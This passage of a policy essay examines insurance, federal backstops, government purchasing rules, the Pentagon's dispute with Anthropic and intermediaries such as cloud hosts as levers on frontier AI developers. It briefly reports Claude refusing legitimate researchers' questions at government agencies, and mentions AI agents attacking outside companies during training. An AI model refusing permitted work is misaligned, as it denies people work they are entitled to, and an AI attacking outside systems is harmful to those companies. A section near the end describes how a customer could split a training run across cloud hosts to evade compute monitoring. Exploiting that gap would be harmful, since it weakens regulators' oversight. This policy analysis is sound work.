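The case for the mandate therefore depends on what the insurer would do besides charging a premium. It could refuse to cover a developer that didn't secure its model's weights, or pay for research that every developer could use. It could also make overconfident managers discuss disasters they would rather ignore. These effects could be much larger than the ones in the example, but they are much harder to predict.

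### What the two sides dispute

Trout and his critics agree that cyber insurers often priced risk crudely, that better incident data would help and that insurers won't make AI safe without government intervention. Schwarcz also accepted, in earlier work with the insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham, that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that a crude premium based on size gives a developer no reason to be careful. Trout replies that such a premium still discourages the developer from deploying AI too quickly, because it rises as the developer expands. He is right that it would have some effect, but that effect would be small if the premium only equaled the cost of a few days' computing.

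Schwarcz and Wolff observe that insurers limit or exclude coverage of catastrophes, whereas Trout argues that insurers who have to cover them take them very seriously. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200. According to Trout, the insurers' figure turned out to be about right.

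That is impressive, though it doesn't show that insurers made the plants safer. Serious incidents at American plants have since become more than ten times rarer, but a strict federal regulator supervised the plants throughout. Cyber insurance has a poor record without such a regulator. The evidence therefore supports adding a specialised insurer to regulation more than replacing regulation with one. Trout himself says the two can complement each other, although he admits that private oversight might leave the government with less expertise of its own.

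Real insurance quotes would help settle the argument over pricing. If a developer were quoted a much lower price than another of similar size because it had better safeguards, Schwarcz and Wolff would be too pessimistic. If both were quoted the same price despite the difference in safeguards, AI cover would be repeating the early history of cyber insurance.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that use AI still rely on policies that don't mention it, which insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times from October 2026. Silent cover gives businesses little reason to use AI carefully, because the insurer hasn't charged for the risk and customers pay the same whether or not they are careful.

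In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 applies only to defamation and similar wrongs, and CG 35 08 applies to liability for products and completed work. The National Law Review points out that "arising out of" is a broad phrase, so an insurer may not have to show that AI was the only cause of the harm.

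The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that a business could lose its cover just because someone suing it claims that AI was involved.

State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to The Information, which CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. But approval allows insurers to use an exclusion without requiring them to. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Insurers have so far added few of the exclusions to actual policies. Marsh has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer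 imposes AI exclusions.

A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million, and AIUC and the reinsurer Munich Re up to $50 million. Under one of Munich Re's products, the insurer and customer agree on an accuracy target for a model, and the policy pays if the model falls short. AIUC insures only companies that pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. This arrangement is close to what officials wanted from cyber insurers in 2012. However, one of AIUC's named customers, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, became a policyholder only in February 2026, too recently for claims to show whether the audits prevent harm.

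Some of these policies cover a model only if the customer has listed it, and only for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

Abraham and the law professor Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI insurance are exaggerated, and expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right, but the growth of cyber insurance shows that companies wanted to buy it, not that it made them more secure.

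CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. Exclusions could also make AI safer, because a business that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to choose a reliable model. But the business can't easily make the developer pay. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Several developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, against which they promise to protect their customers.

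### Cover for frontier developers

AI developers need far more cover than their customers but can buy very little. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

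According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that its insurance might not cover all the harm its models could cause, and that even the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so the $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example would use up nearly all of it.

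Insurers face other obstacles besides size. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared generative AI with nine standard conditions for an insurable risk and found concerns with all but one. Insurers can't tell how a customer uses AI, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. They also can't say what a typical claim costs. Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion.

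Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captive insurers. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it doesn't put an outsider's money at risk.

Some officials hope to use a different kind of insurance. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that directors' insurance could help to enforce the White House Accord. If a company's own controls had flagged a safety problem, an insurer might refuse to cover the directors who ignored it. Directors would then have a personal reason to fix such problems, but also a reason to prevent anyone from reporting them in writing.

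### How nuclear insurance works

The usual model for insuring AI catastrophes is the Price–Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power on the scale it needed. At first, insurers provided $60 million of cover for each plant, the government promised another $500 million, and the act capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry.

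Today a nuclear operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, all the operators share the cost, up to about $158 million for each reactor, or about $15 billion in all. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

Claims go to the operator even if a supplier was at fault, so insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident. The drawback is that operators don't have to pay in full for the worst accidents.

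CSIS doubts that Congress could simply copy the nuclear insurance scheme for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. This is a serious problem for a scheme that insures the businesses, but less so for one that insures the developers, who are even fewer than the nuclear operators. However, a dozen developers would then have to share payments that nuclear operators spread over a hundred reactors.

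### Would a federal backstop weaken care?

CSIS proposes that the government cover catastrophic AI losses above what insurers and the industry can pay. Congress would design this backstop in advance but wait for better data on incidents before deciding its size. The law would define which failures qualified, how large the losses had to be and who would decide, to avoid another dispute like Merck's. CSIS cites a possible design from a July 2026 report whose 37 co-authors included staff of AIUC, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

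CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that paid for the CSIS study, developed this idea, which is a reason to look for other support for it. The funding doesn't affect the argument for a backstop.

According to CSIS, the backstop would cost nothing if the catastrophe never happened. But a free guarantee is valuable even if nobody claims on it, and it can make companies less careful. The 2026 report that CSIS cites says this happened with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism without charging them in advance.

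How much a backstop weakens a developer's incentive to take care depends on whether it also limits what the developer owes. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the developer has $50 billion to lose, but a law modelled on Price–Anderson capped its liability at the first $500 million plus a fifth of a $20 billion industry fund.

| Arrangement | Loss the developer counts | Safety spending | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
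|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $50 billion | $216 million | 0.63% |
| Free backstop, with the developer still fully liable | $50 billion | $216 million | 0.63% |
| Backstop with limited liability | $4.5 billion | $0 | 2% |
| Backstop with a premium that matches the risk | $1 trillion | $1,314 million | 0.14% |

A free backstop doesn't change the developer's spending if it pays only what the developer can't. It may make customers and investors less cautious, since they would expect the government to limit the damage. Limited liability is much worse because, in the example, it leaves the developer with too little at stake to spend anything on safety, which more than triples the chance of catastrophe. Even if all five contributors to the fund agreed on the best spending for the group, they would choose only $102 million. Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little harm, because companies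 don't take much more care once the possible loss is very large. That may be true of some companies, but nobody has measured it for frontier developers.

A government that charged for its guarantee could make developers more careful than they are now. In the example, a promise to cover the $950 billion that the developer can't pay is worth about $6 billion. If the price fell whenever the developer became safer, the developer would spend the amount on safety that was best for society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly suggests premiums that would work like a tax on risk and could pay for safety research.

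But to base its charge on risk, the government would have to know how much each precaution changed the chance of catastrophe, and it can't measure this any better than an insurer can. If it charged by revenue instead, it would repeat the cyber insurers' mistake. It could more easily make the guarantee depend on precautions that an inspector can check, such as secure storage for model weights. A developer that failed an inspection would remain liable for everything it could pay.

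## The record of government purchasing requirements

A government can influence a company by refusing to buy from it, even without regulating or insuring it. Since the 1980s, the US government has used this power to demand more secure computers, and it now buys AI from several frontier developers. CNAS recommends that governments use their purchasing to show developers that they want safe AI.

### How one buyer can change a product for everyone

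Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security feature costs $50 million to develop, and that a supplier makes $1 billion a year in profit, 10 per cent of it from the government. If the government will buy only products with the feature, the supplier can spend $50 million to keep $100 million a year in profit. Once the feature exists, the supplier might as well put it in every copy, including those sold to customers who never asked for it.

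The same requirement can fail in several ways:

- If the government provides only 1 per cent of the profit, the supplier has $10 million at stake and will give up the sales.
- If other customers dislike the feature, the supplier may build a separate government version and leave the ordinary product as it was.
- If agencies that make 60 per cent of the purchases grant waivers, only $40 million is at stake, which is less than the feature costs.
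- If nobody can check whether the feature works, the supplier can save $50 million by lying.

One success came with Microsoft in 2023, after Chinese hackers read the email of officials at the State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed activity logs, which most customers didn't have. Under pressure from the US cyber-security agency, Microsoft agreed to give many of these logs to all customers at no extra charge. The concession was fairly cheap because Microsoft had already paid to develop the logs. Bad publicity probably mattered as much as the government's purchases.

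### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a mathematically verified design. At level C2, each user has to log in, the owner of a file can decide who reads it, and the system records who did what. A 1987 policy gave federal agencies five years to bring computers shared by people with different access rights up to C2, a goal that became known as "C2 by '92".

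The lecture slides *Orange Book* describe level C2 as a simple enhancement of existing systems that didn't break any applications. B2 would break many, and A1 meant designing a system from scratch. The computer maker Digital spent most of the 1980s on a system intended to reach A1, then cancelled it in 1990, partly because it expected too few customers.

Even C2 took a long time to certify. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the evaluations as time-consuming and costly for vendors. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996, but Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) announced its C2 rating only on 2 December 1999, eleven weeks before the release of its successor, Windows 2000. The rating was also narrow. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, the evaluators had examined one version with one additional security patch, on particular models of Compaq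 computer. A customer who installed a later patch was no longer running the evaluated system.

An earlier version of Windows NT kept its security rating only if nobody connected it to a network, as Lee (1996) pointed out in *Novell's Approach To Red Book Evaluation*. Lee worked for Novell, a competitor, but the evaluation had covered only standalone machines. Few agencies would buy a server to use without a network.

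When the deadline arrived in July 1992, Windows NT wasn't yet on sale. Agencies were buying large numbers of personal computers that ran MS-DOS, which didn't require users to log in. The policy didn't cover computers with only one user, so an agency could comply and still own thousands of unprotected machines.

The rule may have done more good later. Microsoft designed Windows NT with C2 in mind, and in 2001 Windows XP brought the same technology, including features the Defense Department had asked for in the 1980s, to millions of home users. But businesses would have wanted logins and file permissions anyway, and other systems already had them. These features also didn't stop worms such as Slammer, which didn't need a password.

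### A signature instead of an evaluation

The next big attempt replaced slow evaluation with a supplier's signed statement that it follows specified security practices. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds that several federal agencies installed. President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, told agencies to obtain these signed statements, called attestations. The White House approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. Agencies had until September 2024 to collect it for most of their software.

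A senior executive signed a statement that the company protected the systems on which it built software, tried to check the origin of outside code and looked for vulnerabilities before release. A supplier that couldn't sign could submit a plan to fix the problem while the agency asked OMB for an extension or a waiver. The supplier didn't have to prove much. Lipner explains in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that it didn't even have to produce a document describing its process.

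In January 2025 Biden ordered that suppliers submit evidence and that officials check some of it. He also wanted to write attestation into the general federal purchasing rules, but the Trump administration dropped that plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the attestation requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB as complaining that the policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reports that each agency now sets its own requirements and may still use the attestation form.

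OMB was right that the policy was unproven, but it ended the requirement only 16 months after the main deadline, before anyone had measured its effect. Lipner, who now runs SAFECode, a software industry group, didn't find the form especially burdensome. He worries that suppliers will have to prepare different paperwork for different agencies. This would weaken the government's main advantage as a buyer, since a supplier can spread the cost of meeting one standard over all its federal sales but would have to pay separately to meet each agency's. He also says that almost any company with a mature security programme already met the requirements. The form therefore probably changed little at careful companies, and careless ones could sign it without meeting the requirements.

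### FedRAMP and CMMC

Two other programmes require more than a signature. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has set security requirements for cloud services that agencies use. An outside assessor tests the service, and once one agency has authorised it, others can reuse the results. The provider hires and pays the assessor, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues removed in their Gujarat experiment.

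FedRAMP is expensive. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that providers' estimates of the cost ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. In a GAO survey published in 2019, 15 of 24 agencies said they didn't always use authorised services, and one was using 90 unauthorised ones. Large cloud providers often meet the strictest requirements with separate government versions, so other customers don't get all the benefits. In 2023 hackers read officials' email by breaking into a service that had FedRAMP authorisation, though one failure doesn't show how many others the programme prevented.

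The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers contractors' own systems. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but the department mostly accepted their claims of compliance without checking them. It announced CMMC in 2019 to add outside assessments, simplified the programme in 2021 after complaints about cost, and started to put it into contracts only in November 2025. It estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small contractor about $105,000 every three years, not counting the security measures.

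### The price of a false statement

The False Claims Act gives these signatures some legal force. The government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A whistleblower who brings a case can receive up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. In 2021 the Justice Department began a campaign to use the Act against contractors with poor cyber-security.

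| Company and year | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2019 | $8.6 million | It sold video surveillance software with flaws it had known about for years |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented how well it met the security requirements in its contracts |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a security score of 104 out of 110, learned from a consultant that the true score was −142, and took almost a year to correct it |
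| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | It sold gene-sequencing systems with security weaknesses while claiming to meet security standards |

These are small sums for a large company. In the invented example, a supplier that saved $50 million by lying would still come out ahead after a $9 million settlement. A whistleblower's reward may deter better, because it gives engineers who know the truth a reason to report it. A company can also lose future contracts. But the Act works only if the company has made a specific claim that a court can test. Where agencies stopped collecting the attestation form, prosecutors lost one such claim.

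A frontier developer's promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be almost impossible to enforce, but a signed statement that its test environments had no internet connection would be much easier to check against the developer's records.

### Why the effect is so hard to measure

The effect of a purchasing rule is hard to measure because the rule usually applies to every federal agency on the same date, leaving no similar agencies without it for comparison. Suppliers also choose whether to sell to the government, and those that do may already be more careful than those that don't. After SolarWinds, software companies faced new questions from customers and insurers as well as a new federal form, so it would be hard to tell which of these caused any improvement in their products.

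Since 2014, companies have needed a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic security controls, to win some British central government contracts. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The controls probably help, but selection may account for some of the difference, because certified companies may also take other precautions.

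CMMC could provide better evidence, because the Defense Department is adding it to contracts over three years. Researchers could compare contractors whose contracts came up for renewal early with similar ones whose contracts came up later. They could measure security by scanning the contractors' internet-facing computers instead of counting reported breaches. The comparison would understate the effect if the later contractors prepared before their contracts came up for renewal.

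### What governments ask for when they buy AI

Federal rules for buying AI mostly concern how agencies will use it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to test AI systems before using them for high-impact decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit, though senior officials could waive this requirement. It also told them to avoid dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training models on the government's private data without permission. In December 2025, following an order from President Trump, OMB told agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. These rules do little about the risk that a developer's agents will attack an outside company during training.

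FedRAMP also applies to AI services in the cloud. Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The programme assesses the service that agencies use, not what the model might do or how well the developer protects its other systems.

California tells state agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it. In Europe, public buyers can choose to use model contract clauses, published in 2025, that require suppliers of high-risk AI to manage its risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Like the federal rules, these clauses focus on the people affected by a particular system.

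### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used its purchases to ask developers for fewer restrictions. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those of the commercial product but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

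That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

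Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
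|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
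| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't reject the California court's reasoning, because the two laws define the risk differently. The government needed to win only one of the two cases, so the department can still keep Claude out of defence contracts. However, contractors have to remove it only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked on 13 October for the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks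 the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

The government had a reasonable concern. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier who can withhold vital technology is a danger even if it means no harm. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department do so. But Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it couldn't alter, shut down or observe Claude once the department was running it.

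The appeals court's reasoning could discourage safeguards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. According to the California order, a similar incident occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. Safeguards that stop criminals from getting dangerous information will sometimes stop legitimate scientists too. If each refusal makes a supplier look unreliable, developers who want defence contracts have a reason to weaken their safeguards, at least in the government version.

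AI developers have a reason to say less about what their models can't do. Anthropic told its customer that the product wasn't safe for a particular use, which is information that buyers in a market for lemons usually lack. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could also use its designation power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

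### How much leverage a government customer has

Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which describes the company's prospectus. At the revenue pace of the first half of 2026, that would be less than about $330 million a year. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, society would want the developer to spend an extra $1.1 billion on safety, which is more than any developer would spend to keep a customer worth $330 million.

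Government sales are probably a small share of Google's revenue too. Its Pentagon agreement has the same $200 million ceiling, which is less than 0.1 per cent of its parent company's annual revenue, though Google also sells the government other services. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so they evidently wanted something besides immediate revenue. They may have hoped that agencies would come to depend on their products, or that other buyers would follow the government's example.

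Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, told investors that good relations with US government agencies were critical to its business. The government may therefore have far more influence over xAI than over Anthropic. If the government wanted to use that influence to improve safety, xAI would be a good developer to start with, because it failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment.

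The dispute also showed that a government can threaten much more of a company's revenue than its own purchases provide. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. The company had an interest in giving a high estimate, but a loss of that size was plausible. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google, which both sell services to the Pentagon, handled 48 per cent of Anthropic's sales from January to September 2026. Hegseth's announcement would have barred both companies from doing business with Anthropic. But the California court found that he had no legal authority to ban contractors' business unrelated to their government work, and the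 law that the appeals court considered covers only what goes into the government's own contracts. The restrictions that the government can lawfully impose therefore affect much less revenue than Hegseth's announcement threatened.

A government can have more effect as a regulator than as a buyer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer. No federal purchasing rule has changed a frontier model for everyone so quickly. The department later lifted the restrictions.

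CNAS still sees reasons for governments to use purchasing to promote AI safety. Governments have more reason than other customers to care about a catastrophe that would harm the whole country, and their requirements could become industry standards. Businesses struggle to compare models from developers' published documents, so they might welcome test results that a government paid for and released. The government's influence would then extend beyond its small share of sales.

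With so little revenue at stake, a government would do best to ask for precautions that are easy to check and cost little compared with a frontier developer's spending on computing. For example, a contract could require a developer to keep its test environments offline, preserve records of what its agents do, and warn any organisation whose systems they enter. The requirements could also cover models that the developer uses only internally. But a later administration could remove them as easily as OMB withdrew the attestation form, or replace them with a demand for fewer safeguards.

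## Measurements of control through intermediaries

A government that buys too little from a developer to influence it might do better to work through a company that the developer can't easily replace. Intermediaries such as internet providers, payment processors and cloud hosts supply services that others need, and they can refuse to supply them. They usually haven't caused the harm, so the case for making them act is practical. Millions of badly protected computers are used to attack strangers, but each connects to the internet through a provider that could warn the owner or cut the connection.

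Control through intermediaries works best when a few of them handle most of the harmful traffic or money, and when the people they turn away can't easily switch to others. Researchers have measured both conditions for spam.

### Infected computers and their internet providers

Criminals send most spam through botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) therefore used the sources of spam to estimate where infected machines were. Their data came from a spam trap, an internet domain that existed only to receive junk mail. About 138 million internet addresses connected to it between 2005 and 2008. The researchers matched these addresses to 200 internet providers that together had most of the market in 40 countries.

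Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of the world's spam-sending addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. The providers with the most of these addresses were large, established companies, which would be easier for a government to regulate than thousands of small, short-lived ones.

Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in their number of infected machines, and more than tenfold within the same country. The differences also lasted, and 34 providers were among the worst 50 in all four years. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that providers have a lot of freedom to decide how much to do about infections. Having more careless customers is unlikely to explain such large gaps between providers in the same country.

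Internet addresses don't correspond exactly to computers, since several machines can share one address and one machine can use several over time. The researchers repeated their analysis using spam volume and daily counts, and found the same patterns. A bigger problem is that some providers stop customers' computers from sending email directly, which can make their networks look cleaner than they are.

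One provider with more than four million customers told the researchers that it contacted roughly 1,000 of them a month about infections. If only 1 per cent of its customers' machines were infected, that would still be 40,000. The provider had little reason to contact more customers, because it would pay for the phone calls while most of the benefit went to strangers.

The study's evidence that infected machines are concentrated is much stronger than its evidence that governments can reduce infections by pressing providers to clean them up. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010) lists among the findings that government efforts "seem to help". In a simple comparison, countries that had joined an international anti-spam agreement had about 12 per cent fewer infections, but the direction of the effect depended on the statistical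 model.

### Following the money behind spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the weakest point in the spam business. Over three months in 2010, they collected almost a billion links from spam and traced the companies that registered and hosted the advertised shops. They focused on shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases, 76 of which revealed the seller's bank.

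The 76 purchases went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers calculated this figure by assuming that shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all their purchases.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domain names, but a seller could replace a domain name in minutes for a few dollars. Arranging a new account for card payments took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore recommended that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks they had identified.

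### What happened when sellers lost their banks

The card networks could already put pressure on sellers' banks. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a network that receives a complaint about illegal sales warns the seller's bank, which must contest the complaint, stop the sales or face escalating fines. Without this threat, a bank might prefer to keep the seller. Payment companies that specialised in risky sellers could charge 10 per cent or more of each sale, compared with less than 2 per cent for an ordinary shop.

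In late 2011, companies whose products the sellers were copying began a campaign of test purchases and complaints. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes over two years, during which they made 429 successful purchases of their own. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy something:

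| Next purchase after an account closed | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers found another bank, and complaints made little difference to the share that stopped taking payments. But the table includes only closed accounts, so it leaves out the first effect of a complaint, closing an account that might otherwise have stayed open. Moving was also expensive. Banks often held back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that had to leave could lose more than $1 million.

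Complaints hurt sellers of pirated software most. Of their 16 accounts closed after complaints, 6 were followed by no further successful purchase, compared with 4 of 32 for drug sellers. The samples are small, but sellers' messages support the difference, and one wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the pirated-software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to one software maker, which pursued every programme and then every replacement account, while complaints against drug sellers were less thorough.

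The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- They tried to identify test buyers by phoning customers or demanding identity documents. This also drove away real customers, and one marketer said that only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through.
- Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
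- Drug sellers disguised their business as grocery or cosmetics shops. About 10 per cent of their payments were in the wrong category in 2010, but the share had risen to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2012.
- One seller of pirated software took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

By 2016, McCoy was describing payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. These studies measure sellers' access to banks, not how much spam people received, so they can't show how much the public gained.

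### Who could refuse service to an AI developer

Insurers and auditors stand between developers and the public, but several other kinds of company supply things that a developer needs to operate.

| Intermediary | What it can observe | What it can refuse | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Who orders chips, how many and where they go | New chips and technical support | The developer, directly or through its cloud host |
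| Cloud host | Who rents chips, how many, for how long, and how much data enters and leaves | Computing power | The developer, if it rents, and businesses that run its models |
| Model-distribution platform | Published model files, their descriptions and the number of downloads | A place to publish or sell a model | Mainly the developer's customers, and users of public weights |
| Payment firm | Payments, refunds and complaints | Card payments | The developer, but only through its sales |
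| Investor | Accounts, plans and sometimes board papers | New money | The developer |

Payment firms seem to have less power over AI developers than they had over spammers. Large business customers can pay by bank transfer, and a developer with billions of dollars in cash could keep training models without any card sales. Payment firms also can't see what a developer's agents do during a test. Investors see more and can influence a company that needs to raise money, but they expect to profit from its growth and can't easily withdraw their money once they have invested.

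Chip suppliers and cloud hosts have more control, because nobody can train a frontier model without a huge amount of computing power. A chip supplier's influence is strongest before delivery, whereas a cloud host can cut off a customer during a training run.

### What a cloud host can and can't see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud hosts as intermediaries. It proposes that hosts protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check that those customers follow the rules, and restrict service to those that don't. Governments already rely on airlines and banks in a similar way, to check passengers' identities and report suspicious payments respectively.

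A host can identify its largest customers without new technology, because its billing records already show how many chips each customer rents and for how long. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model. Reaching it would have taken tens of thousands of the best chips of the time about three months, so few customers could have done so.

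A customer could try to hide a large training run by starting it with one host and then moving to another. If each host supplied 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, neither would see a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that hosts also monitor how fast a customer uses computing power, since that rate would look unusual even if the total at each host stayed below the threshold.

It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for. In one experiment, software identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model a computer was running. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose a host has 10,000 jobs a month, of which ten are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and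 about 500 other jobs, so 98 per cent of the alarms would be false. Most of those false alarms would disappear if the host first excluded from the check every customer with too few chips to train a frontier model.

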